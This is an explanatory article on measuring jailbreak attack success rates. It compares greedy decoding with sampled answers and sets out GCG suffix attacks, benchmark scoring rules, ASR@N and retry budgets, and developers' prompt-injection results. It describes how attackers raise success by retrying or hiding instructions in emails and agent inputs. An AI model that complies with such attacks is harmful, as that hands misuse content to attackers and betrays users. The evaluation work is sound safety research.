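# Greedy decoding versus sampled outputs when measuring jailbreak success

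## How a language model produces an answer and how a jailbreak test scores it

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to produce content its developers trained it to withhold, such as malware or a plan for fraud. To measure a model's vulnerability, testers send it a list of harmful tasks, usually reworded or extended by an attack, and count how often the model produces the harmful content. Researchers commonly rank attacks, defences and models by the resulting percentage, called the attack success rate (ASR).

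The number of successful jailbreaks a tester counts depends on how the tester generates answers. For any input, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a separate procedure uses those probabilities to produce one answer. If the tester always takes the most probable next word, the answer will be the same on nearly every run. Drawing each word at random according to its probability, as chat services commonly do, may produce a harmful answer on some runs and a refusal on others.

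The request is the harmful task as worded in the test set. The prompt is the text the tester sends to the model, which may be the request itself or a version of it changed by an attack. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, then labels the model's answer as harmful or not.

### From token probabilities to a whole answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ already written, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer of $T$ tokens is therefore the product of the single steps:

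$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token in a 150-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about one in seven million. Any single long answer may therefore be very unlikely, and the chance of a harmful answer depends on the total probability of all the answers that a judge would label harmful.

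Decoding is the name for the picking step. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, which Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, write as

$$y_t = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. Sampling draws the token at random according to the model's probabilities. In its plain form, known as ancestral sampling in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022), the software goes on drawing until the end token comes up, and each answer appears with exactly the probability that the product formula gives it.

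Most systems that sample also reshape the probabilities first. Temperature, written $\tau$ here, divides every token's score $u_v$ before the conversion into probabilities:

$$P_\tau(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v/\tau)}{\sum_{w} \exp(u_w/\tau)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the more likely tokens, and higher temperatures flatten the distribution. The formula is undefined at zero, but as $\tau$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, so "temperature 0" in a paper's settings means greedy decoding.

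Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, a set $V_k$, and rescales their probabilities so that they again sum to one:

$$P_k(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{w \in V_k} P(w)} \ \text{ for } v \in V_k, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With $k = 1$ this is greedy decoding again. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, rescales in the same way but chooses the set differently. It keeps the smallest set $V_\theta$ of most probable tokens that satisfies

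$$\sum_{w \in V_\theta} P(w) \ge \theta$$

where the threshold $\theta$ is the "p" of the name. A single token may be enough where the model is nearly certain of the next word, while hundreds may stay in where many words would fit.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) devised top-p because neither beam search nor plain sampling produced good prose with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable whole text, fell into loops, and the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition. Plain sampling drifted into incoherence, which they attributed to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens whose combined probability is substantial. Their experiments concerned free continuation of web text, and they placed some kinds of dialogue between that and tightly constrained tasks such as translation, so current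 chat models may be less prone to loops. The finding helps explain why people who build systems for readers adopted sampling, though people who test such systems mostly did not.

### A refusal can sit on top of a likely success

The greedy answer may not be the model's most probable answer. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) classes greedy decoding as only an approximate way to find the most probable sequence, and Holtzman and colleagues consider an exact search intractable for models of this kind. The two-step tree below shows how the two answers can differ. Its numbers are invented, and the second token stands for everything after the opening.

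| First token | Second token | Probability of the whole answer | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" (0.40) | a refusal (0.60) | 0.240 | harmless |
| "Sorry" (0.40) | a refusal in other words (0.40) | 0.160 | harmless |
| "Sure" (0.35) | the harmful content (0.90) | 0.315 | harmful |
| "Sure" (0.35) | a harmless substitute (0.10) | 0.035 | harmless |
| "First" (0.25) | the harmful content (0.80) | 0.200 | harmful |
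| "First" (0.25) | a harmless substitute (0.20) | 0.050 | harmless |

Greedy decoding starts with "Sorry", because its probability of 0.40 is higher than the 0.35 and 0.25 of the other first tokens. It then takes the more likely of the two refusals, which gives an answer with a probability of 0.24. The most probable whole answer is "Sure" followed by the harmful content, at 0.315, but greedy decoding never produces it because it chooses the first token without considering what follows. The two harmful answers have a combined probability of 0.515, so sampling from the model produces harmful content slightly more than half the time, while a greedy test of the same prompt records a refusal every time.

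The 0.515 is the per-sample success probability $p$, the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. It is the sum of $P(y \mid x)$ over all answers $y$ that the judge labels harmful. It depends on both the prompt and the decoding settings. In the example, top-k with $k = 2$ removes the opening "First" and lowers $p$ to 0.42. Top-p with a threshold of 0.7 also removes that opening, but it removes the harmless ending after "Sure" as well, and $p$ is 0.47.

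Greedy decoding can also overstate how often a jailbreak succeeds. If we swap the labels "harmful" and "harmless" in the same tree, the greedy output is a success, but 51.5 percent of samples fail.

### From an answer to a success rate

An attack is a method for turning a request into a prompt that is more likely to get the model to comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which appends a string of tokens to the request. It searches automatically for a string that raises the probability of a fixed compliant opening such as "Sure, here is". This affirmative-target objective specifies only the opening of the answer. "Greedy" refers to the search for the string, not to how the attacked model decodes its answer.

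Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark built around 100 harmful requests, put the attacker's task in one line. Given a harmful goal $G$, find a prompt $P$ such that

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}$$

The expression $\text{LLM}(P)$ treats the answer as a function of the prompt, which is correct under greedy decoding. Under sampling, the answer is a random draw, so the same prompt can meet the condition on one run and fail it on the next. The tester then has to decide whether success means harm in a single draw, a given probability of harm, or harm in at least one of $N$ draws.

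In the larger benchmark *HarmBench*, with 510 harmful behaviours, the success rate is an average of verdicts. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, take the prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that an attack has generated for a behaviour $y$, let the model $f$ answer each of them once, and compute

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where the classifier $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Other testers take the share over requests, with one final prompt for each. An ASR has no fixed meaning until the tester states the counting rule, which includes how many answers each prompt got and what the judge accepted.

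Judges' criteria for a successful jailbreak have changed over the years. Under the early rule-based test, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) adopted from Zou and colleagues, an attack succeeded if the answer contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". This test counts gibberish as a success, and it counts an answer as a failure if it calls the task illegal but then carries it out. For their benchmark of harmful behaviours, Zou and colleagues also defined success as a reasonable attempt at the behaviour, and acknowledged that a person might have to decide whether an answer met that standard.

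Mazeika and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 13B model to act as the judge. They count an answer as a success if the tested model clearly tried to do the harmful task, even if the code it wrote would not run, because they want to measure the model's safeguards separately from its skill. Chao and colleagues use Llama 3 70B, also from Meta, and instruct it to label an answer unsafe only if it gives specific details, and safe if it opens by complying but contains no harmful content. The same answer can therefore count as a success under one standard and a failure under the other. Human judges also disagree sometimes. When Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, the experts agreed about 95 percent of the time.

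### How one greedy answer became the usual test

In 2023, Zou and colleagues varied the decoding settings by model when they tested whether strings found on open models would also work on commercial ones. For the ChatGPT and Claude models, they set temperature and top-p to 0 to get deterministic results. Google's PaLM-2 gave harmful answers more often at its default settings, a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.95. The researchers kept those defaults, drew 8 answers, and counted a success if any of the 8 showed the target behaviour.

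All of these models appear in one results table. The best row gives success rates of 86.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 66.0 percent for PaLM-2, 46.9 percent for GPT-4 and 2.1 percent for Claude 2. That row also counts a request as a success if any of four attack strings works. Under the procedure Zou and colleagues describe, a request therefore had up to 32 chances to succeed on PaLM-2 and up to 4 on each of the other models, so the PaLM-2 figure should not be ranked with the others.

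In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues cited this paper and two others as prior work that assumed greedy decoding, and they adopted the same assumption for their own benchmark "to improve evaluation efficiency". The citation is accurate for this paper's ChatGPT and Claude tests but doesn't account for PaLM-2. Their benchmark covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences, and fifty answers per prompt instead of one would have meant fifty times as much text to generate and judge.

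Two months later, Chao and colleagues gave repeatability as their reason for decoding greedily. Every model in their benchmark runs at temperature 0, so that another laboratory can send the archived prompts and expect the archived answers. The arithmetic of graphics processors still introduces some randomness, but they found it usually negligible on a tester's own machines. Running some models through a hosting company shifted the ASR by at most 1 to 3 percent. Results can still change under any decoding rule if a provider changes the model. Chao and colleagues report that the success of GCG on OpenAI's models fell substantially after they released the prompts, probably because of safety patches.

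Both benchmarks use greedy decoding, but they are not interchangeable because they set different limits on answer length. Chao and colleagues let models write up to 150 tokens by default, while Mazeika and colleagues allowed 512. Mazeika and colleagues had found that answer length could change an ASR by up to 30 percent under the older phrase-matching judges.

A third attraction of greedy decoding is that it gives one clear outcome. Lin and colleagues explain that a greedy test follows a single path, so the judge's verdict on that path decides the result. With top-k sampling and $k = 10$, an answer of only 20 tokens has $10^{20}$ possible versions. That makes it hard to prove that no harmful answer exists, but it matters much less for estimating how often harm occurs, because a tester can draw answers and count the harmful ones. Lin and colleagues think this would also take too many samples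 to be practical, arguing that the sample must grow with the number of possible answers. That seems wrong for estimating a single proportion, where the error depends on the proportion and the number of draws, although very rare harm takes many draws to find.

All three reasons mattered in 2023 and 2024. Most evaluations still used only greedy decoding in mid-2025, according to Lin and colleagues.

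In their position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) list faults in the field's datasets, attack algorithms and scoring methods. One fault is testing only with greedy decoding. They grant that it is "convenient and deterministic" but object that it does not match chat services, which sample. A model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still produce harmful answers in a significant share of samples, and a prompt that works under greedy decoding may not work reliably in real use. Greedy testing also prevents researchers from reducing noise in the usual way, by averaging over repeated samples.

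They base the claim about hidden harm on earlier work by Scholten et al. (2024) and Hughes et al. (2024). Their own case studies concern other faults, such as chat formatting and disagreement between judges. In arguing the opposing side, they defend small datasets and note that machine learning has advanced despite flawed metrics, but they don't defend greedy decoding itself.

Their compute figures also weaken the efficiency argument, at least for attacks that need a lot of computation. GCG at its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) to produce one prompt. They count one pass per token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. A hundred sampled answers would add 50,000 passes, about a fifth of what the search used, plus the judging. For a fixed jailbreak template that needs no search, the hundred answers would account for nearly all the computation.

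The second entry about decoding on Beyer and colleagues' list is the mixing of single-trial and many-trial attacks. In a single-trial attack such as GCG, the attacker optimizes a prompt and then tests it with one greedy answer. In a many-trial attack, the attacker queries the model repeatedly and stops at the first success. Repeated queries give the model more chances to produce a harmful answer and the judge more chances to mislabel a harmless one as harmful. Beyer and colleagues want papers to keep the two kinds of attack clearly apart and to account for the judge's false positives in many-trial results. They propose that testers replace the single greedy answer with several answers sampled under realistic settings and judge each one independently.

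## Deciding which success rate answers the question

A tester who samples several answers to each prompt can calculate a success rate in several ways, and the results can differ by a factor of ten or more. Suppose a test set contains 100 requests, each with one prompt. On 80 of them the model never gives a harmful answer, so the per-sample success probability $p$ is 0. On 15 requests $p$ is 0.02, and on the last 5 it is 0.6. Greedy decoding produces a harmful answer only on those 5. This invented example assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the tester knows every $p$ exactly, whereas a real tester has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of samples.

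### Six ways to count success

Let $n$ be the number of requests and $p_i$ the per-sample success probability for request $i$. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the greedy answer to that request's prompt is harmful, and 0 otherwise.

| Rate | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy ASR | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i$ | 5% |
| Single-sample ASR | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | 3.3% |
| ASR@N | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$ | 14.5% for $N=50$ |
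| Share of requests with $p$ above a threshold $t$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i > t]$ | 5% for $t=0.1$, 20% for $t=0.01$ |
| Success in every one of $k$ repeats | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^k$ | 0.4% for $k=5$ |
| Average worst severity among $N$ answers | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{j \le N} S_{ij}\right]$ | depends on the severity scores $S_{ij}$ |

Greedy ASR is higher than single-sample ASR here because a greedy test counts a request with $p = 0.6$ as a full success and a request with $p = 0.02$ as a full failure. With other numbers, greedy ASR could be lower.

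To calculate ASR@N, let $p$ be the probability that one answer to a request is harmful. If the answers are independent, all $N$ are harmless with probability $(1-p)^N$, so at least one is harmful with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.02$ and 50 answers, that is about 0.64. The 15 requests at that level therefore add about 9.5 expected successes, and the 5 easy requests add almost 5, for a total of about 14.5 percent. The total is 7.7 percent with 10 answers and 18.0 percent with 100. It cannot exceed 20 percent, because 80 of the 100 requests have no harmful answers at all.

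With $N = 1$, the formula gives the single-sample ASR. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses both "ASR@1" and "ASR" for the success rate with one attempt per request.

A tester can't calculate ASR@N from the single-sample ASR alone. Putting the average of 0.033 into $1-(1-p)^{50}$ gives 81 percent, but the true ASR@50 is 14.5 percent. The 5 easy requests account for 3.0 of the 3.3 percentage points of single-sample ASR, and repeated successes on the same request don't raise ASR@N. For $N$ above 1, using the average in this formula gives the right result only if every request has the same $p$, and otherwise overstates ASR@N.

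The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. That is reasonable when a tester sends one fixed prompt in a fresh conversation each time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that it need not describe attacks that adapt to earlier answers. An attacker may also send a different prompt on each attempt. If the prompts are fixed in advance and the $j$-th has success probability $p_{ij}$, the chance of at least one success is

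$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{N} (1 - p_{ij})$$

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* models a best-of-N attack in which the attacker draws a new adversarial prompt at random for each attempt. The success probability then reflects randomness in both the prompt and the answer. A success rate "at 100 attempts" can therefore mean 100 answers to one prompt or one answer to each of 100 prompts, and readers need to know which.

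For worst severity, the judge gives each answer a score instead of a yes or no. Nguyen and colleagues use one judge that scores refusals at 0 and other answers up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing they are, and they keep the highest score among the answers to each request. If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, the expected worst score for a request is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{j \le N} S_j\right] = \sum_{s=1}^{M} \left[1 - (1 - P(S \ge s))^N\right]$$

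Each term is the chance that at least one of the $N$ answers reaches level $s$. Take a scale with 0 for harmless, 1 for vaguely harmful and 2 for usable harmful content. Suppose an answer scores at least 1 with probability 0.6 and scores 2 with probability 0.02. The average answer scores 0.62, but the most harmful of 50 scores 1.64 on average. The first few answers contribute almost all of the first point, and the remaining 0.64 comes from the rare usable answers.

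### A threshold on one answer

The share of requests with $p$ above a threshold resembles a quantity that Lin and colleagues define, which they call the jailbreak oracle. Their introduction asks whether a model, a prompt and a decoding strategy together will produce a jailbreak with at least a given likelihood. That could refer to the total probability of harm, but the formal definition concerns a single answer. It asks whether there is some answer $\hat{r}$ that the judge labels harmful and that satisfies

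$$P(\hat{r} \mid x) \ge \tau(|\hat{r}|), \qquad \tau(m) = \epsilon \cdot \mathcal{L}_m$$

Here $|\hat{r}|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the average probability of the first $m$ tokens of an answer sampled from the model. The tester chooses $\epsilon$. The threshold shrinks with length because every long answer is improbable, so a fixed threshold would rule out all but the shortest answers.

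This test can rank two models in the opposite order from $p$. Suppose the first model gives one fixed refusal half the time and otherwise picks evenly among a million different harmful answers, all of the same length. Its $p$ is 0.5, but each harmful answer has a probability of only one in two million. $\mathcal{L}_m$ is about 0.25, so with $\epsilon = 0.001$ the threshold is about 0.00025, and no harmful answer reaches it. The second model gives the fixed refusal 99.9 percent of the time and a single harmful answer otherwise. Its $p$ is only 0.001, yet with the same $\epsilon$ the harmful answer passes the threshold of about 0.000998. By this criterion the second model is vulnerable and the first is not, although the first is 500 times as likely to produce harm. The oracle checks whether any particular harmful text is probable enough to pass the threshold, so someone who wants to know how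 often harm occurs needs $p$ instead.

### What an attack success rate estimates

If one set of probabilities gives rates from 0.4 to 20 percent, readers need a rule for deciding which published rates can be compared. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take one from statistics and the social sciences. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a population quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Similarly, the survival rate in a clinical trial matters because it is evidence about patients in general. Two-year survival on a new drug can't be meaningfully compared with three-year survival on an old one, however large the trial was.

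For a jailbreak test, a threat model fixes the estimand. As Chouldechova and colleagues define it, the threat model has three parts:

- the success criterion, which settles what kind of answer really counts as harmful
- the distribution of harmful goals from which the test requests come
- the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge of the model

The tester also has to choose an aggregation rule, which turns the verdicts on single attempts into one verdict per goal. The "one-shot" rule gives the single-sample ASR, and the "Top 1 of K" rule gives ASR@N with $N = K$.

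Comparing two ASRs supports a conclusion about safety or about attacks only under two conditions. First, it has to make sense to compare the two estimands, which they call conceptual coherence. Second, each ASR has to be a valid measurement of its own estimand, so the test requests must represent the goals and the judge must match the success criterion. Larger samples can't fix either failure. In the 100-request example, 3.3 percent and 14.5 percent are both exactly right, but the difference between them isn't evidence about the model. One comparison they criticise was between a method with 392 answers per request and a method with only one.

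Their own experiment shows that the same set of answers can support different conclusions about whether temperature makes a model less safe, depending on the estimand. They ran 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings and drew 49 answers per prompt under each setting. Single-sample ASR stayed at around 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more prompts moved from a probability of practically zero to a small positive one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 answers.

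The framework doesn't specify which threat model a tester should choose. It also allows definitions that are precise but bad, such as Chouldechova and colleagues' example of defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". They exempt testers who only want to find examples of bad behaviour, since one harmful answer proves that the behaviour is possible, whatever its probability.

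### Matching the rate to the purpose

#### An attacker who can retry

Someone who wants malware and can press "regenerate" needs only one harmful answer. Retrying after a refusal takes little effort, and they keep the harmful answer even if the model refuses later. ASR@N measures this attacker's success, with $N$ set to the number of tries they can make.

Sampling many answers per request can give a much higher success rate than sampling one. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, with no attack and at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the Ollama software they used. With one answer per request, none of the 50 succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 answers per request, half succeeded according to the judge that scores how specific and convincing an answer is, and about 42 percent did according to an informal manual check. The model is small and dates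 from 2023, and nobody has checked that judge against independent labels in this setting. Even so, by the manual estimate, the one-answer test missed about 21 requests that the model would answer harmfully if asked often enough.

The main objection is that ASR@N rises with $N$ for every model. For any $p$ above zero, $1-(1-p)^N$ approaches 1 as $N$ grows. Plain sampling at any positive temperature gives every token, and therefore every possible answer, some probability, including the harmful answers. With enough attempts, ASR@N would then reach practically 100 percent for every model on every request that has a possible harmful answer. Only truncation, such as top-k or top-p, can make $p$ exactly zero. At $N = 1000$, requests with $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.5$ both count as near-certain successes.

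This is a good argument against very large budgets and against leaving $N$ unstated, but I don't think it rules out the measure, because real budgets are finite. If $p$ is one in a million, a thousand attempts have only a 0.1 percent chance of producing a success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, which would show both the low risk from one attempt and how the risk grows with more. A tester can also state how many attempts give a 95 percent chance of success, which in the example is 4 for the easy requests and 149 for those with $p = 0.02$.

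A second objection is that real attackers can't always retry. Anthropic makes this point about its own tests of AI agents, noting that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection and that attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, whereas ASR@N counts one whenever the tester's judge finds it, even if the attacker couldn't. Fifty sets of chemical instructions, one of them correct, are of limited use to a person who can't tell which one it is.

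#### An attacker with one try

An AI assistant that processes an inbox may read an instruction hidden in an email only once. In that case, the right rate is the single-sample attack success rate (ASR) under the product's settings, or the greedy ASR if the product decodes greedily.

Single-sample ASR is an average, so it hides how the risk is spread across requests. A value of 3.3 percent could come from a test set where every request has $p = 0.033$, or from a set of 1,000 requests where 33 always succeed and the rest never do. A single attempt at a random request is equally likely to succeed in both cases, but ASR@50 is 81 percent in the first and 3.3 percent in the second. The developer's remedy might differ too, since a filter could block 33 known requests more easily than a small risk spread over all of them. Publishing the distribution of $p$ over the requests would show how the risk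 is spread, and it requires no more model runs once the tester has the samples.

#### Many users who each ask once

A developer with a million users is interested in the expected number of harmful answers. If there are $M$ harmful queries in a month and a fraction $w_i$ of them are request $i$, that number is

$$M \sum_{i} w_i p_i$$

With equal weights this is $M$ times the single-sample ASR, so a million queries spread evenly over the 100 example requests would yield about 33,000 harmful answers. This holds even if the queries aren't independent. ASR@N doesn't help here, because with a million queries the chance of at least one harmful answer is practically 1 for almost any model.

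Choosing the weights is difficult. Test sets usually weight every request equally, but real users make some requests more often than others. If the 5 easy requests made up half of the harmful traffic, and the other 95 shared the rest evenly, the rate would be about 30 percent instead of 3.3. Chouldechova and colleagues raise a related problem with comparing types of harm, such as crime and adult content, since the developers of a test set may have written harder requests for one type than for the other. They think the comparison is reasonable if the requests for each type reflect what users actually send. Outside researchers rarely have that information, so an unweighted average may be the best they can do, though it depends on which requests the developers chose to include.

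The expected count also gives an answer about petty fraud the same weight as one about a nerve agent. Worst severity fits better when a single bad answer could do great damage, but like ASR@N, it depends on $N$. Because it takes a maximum, it also favours answers the judge has overrated.

#### A prompt that has to work reliably

Some attackers don't want to read through failures. A person who sells a jailbreak prompt, or builds it into a program that writes thousands of scam messages without supervision, needs it to succeed nearly every time. The share of requests with $p$ above a high threshold, such as 0.9, measures this reliability directly. So does the share that succeed in all $k$ repeats, which is easier to measure because the tester only has to draw $k$ answers per request and check that all are harmful.

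In the example, no request passes a threshold of 0.9. Even the easy requests have only a 0.08 probability of succeeding five times in a row, but they have a 0.99 probability of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If the attacker's program can check the output and ask again, an unreliable prompt is nearly as good as a reliable one. Reliability rates can therefore show that an attack is strong, but they can't support a claim that a model is safe. The threshold is also arbitrary, and a request just below it counts the same as one with $p = 0$.

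If the seller wants one template that works for many requests, the relevant measure is the success rate of the best single template. Chouldechova and colleagues define this by averaging each template's success over requests, then taking the maximum over templates. ASR@N takes the maximum first, so a different attempt can succeed on each request and the result can be much higher. Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish templates tested on new requests from templates tested on the requests used to build them.

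#### A regression test between model versions

The case for greedy ASR is strongest when a developer wants to check quickly, before releasing a new version, whether the model has become easier to jailbreak. Greedy ASR takes little compute and is repeatable, and when the verdict on a request changes between versions, someone can read the two answers side by side.

But the greedy answer may stay the same while the risk changes. Suppose that in the new version of the example model, the 15 requests with $p = 0.02$ move to $p = 0.2$ and greedy decoding still refuses them. Greedy ASR stays at 5 percent, while single-sample ASR rises from 3.3 to 6 percent and ASR@50 from 14.5 to 20 percent. The greedy answer can also change when the risk barely does. In the two-step tree from the previous section, greedy decoding chose "Sorry" at 0.40 over "Sure" at 0.35. Moving 0.03 of probability from "Sorry"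 to "Sure" turns the greedy answer from a refusal into harmful content, but raises $p$ only from 0.515 to 0.542. A greedy test is a good first check of a new version, but a release decision should rest on sampled answers to the same prompts under the same settings.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where a developer's training data for the new version of a model includes the benchmark. The score improves, but it no longer measures what it did for the old version, even if the test is repeated exactly. This problem affects every rate in the table.

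### How developers reported attempts in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, some developers had begun to publish success rates for several different numbers of attempts. Most of these figures concern prompt injection, where the attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. The tests count success per scenario instead of per request, but the arithmetic is the same.

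Anthropic's system card (the testing report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results on the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7, 33.6 and 63 percent for Opus 4.5, and rates as high as 92 percent for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

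The same card reports tests at 1 and 200 attempts using Shade, a Gray Swan attack tool that adapts to the model. In early 2026, VentureBeat reported Opus 4.6's results for computer use, where the agent operates a screen directly. Without added safeguards, the attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 percent within 200.

In July 2026, Anthropic replaced ART with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark in its card for Claude Opus 5, because Claude models had been close to the best possible ART score for several releases. IPI reports results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Gray Swan and several developers built it with help from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

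The last column below is calculated from the one-attempt rate, assuming that every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success.

| Model and test | Source | One attempt | Larger budget | With equal, independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, coding | Anthropic | 0.3% | 10.0% at 200 | 45% |
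| Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, computer use | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | Anthropic | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, IPI | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. In every row the measured rate is below the calculated one, as one would expect if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The card's computer-use results for Opus 5 show this directly. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker's success rate was about 7.5 percent.

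Allowing more attempts also makes differences between robust models easier to see. On the IPI benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 0.2 percent on one attempt to 2.0 percent within 15 for Opus 5, and from 0.5 to 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also points out that one attempt on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Opus 5 was tested without extra safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol was tested as a public service that may have had some. These unequal conditions probably don't favour Opus 5, although Anthropic is reporting on its own product.

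For its Shade tests on Opus 5 and other recent models, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The two can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on detectors that check incoming material for injected instructions, the share of successful coding attacks on its Mythos 5 model fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11 of 40. The Opus 4.5 card reports a similar pattern for Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking in computer use. Safeguards lowered the one-attempt rate from 14.2 to 9.1 percent, while the 200-attempt rate rose from 85.7 to 92.9 percent. The increases amount to a few scenarios and may be noise, so they are weak evidence that safeguards backfire. The results still show that a developer who published only one of the two rates could make the same safeguard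 look like it worked or failed, depending on the rate chosen.

Anthropic reports direct misuse in less detail. It ran each of 61 malicious requests to its coding agent 10 times and reported that Opus 5 refused 89 percent of the time, which gives a single-sample success rate of 11 percent. That rate could mean that about 7 requests always succeed, or that most of the 61 succeed occasionally. An attacker who keeps retrying would succeed on far more requests in the second case.

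VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported results for several different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and neither Google nor Meta showed how the success rate rose with more attempts.

OpenAI's later results for the three GPT-5.6 models are also averages over attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for indirect injections of 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna, which makes Luna look the safest. Anthropic reports success rates within 15 attempts on the IPI benchmark of 20.0 percent for Sol, 30.4 for Terra and 43.9 for Luna, the reverse order. The two tests used different attacks, so the counting rule may not explain the reversal. Finding out would require the success rate for each scenario from both tests.

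## What one greedy answer reveals and what it misses

Researchers who argue that greedy testing understates risk usually compare one greedy answer with many sampled ones. That comparison changes both how the model picks its tokens and how many answers the judge reads. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026, provides data that make it possible to separate the effects of these two changes.

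### One greedy answer against one sampled answer

Across all of Beyer and colleagues' experiments, 16.43 percent of greedy answers and 14.07 percent of single sampled answers succeeded. In most experiments, they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, with no top-k or top-p. A z-test on the two rates gave a p-value (unrelated to the success probability $p$) of 0.063, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal. Because this is above the conventional limit of 0.05, they report no statistically significant difference.

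That doesn't prove the two rates are equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points on a gap of 2.4, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.1 to +4.9 points. The true rates could be the same, or the greedy rate could be a third higher than the sampled rate. To argue for equality, a tester would have to choose in advance a gap too small to matter, perhaps two points, and show that the whole interval falls within it, which this one doesn't. Whether the gap is statistically significant also depends on the sample size. The published figures fit about 1,600 answers of each kind, and with 2,000 of each the same percentages would have given a p-value of about 0.04.

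The lower end of the interval is more informative because it nearly rules out single sampled answers succeeding more often than greedy ones. On average, then, a tester who read one answer per prompt missed almost nothing by using greedy decoding. The results for plain requests, with no attack, also support this. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful greedy answers to 16 of 100 requests and harmful sampled answers to 12. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the counts were 8 and 7. Two models with extra defences showed no difference.

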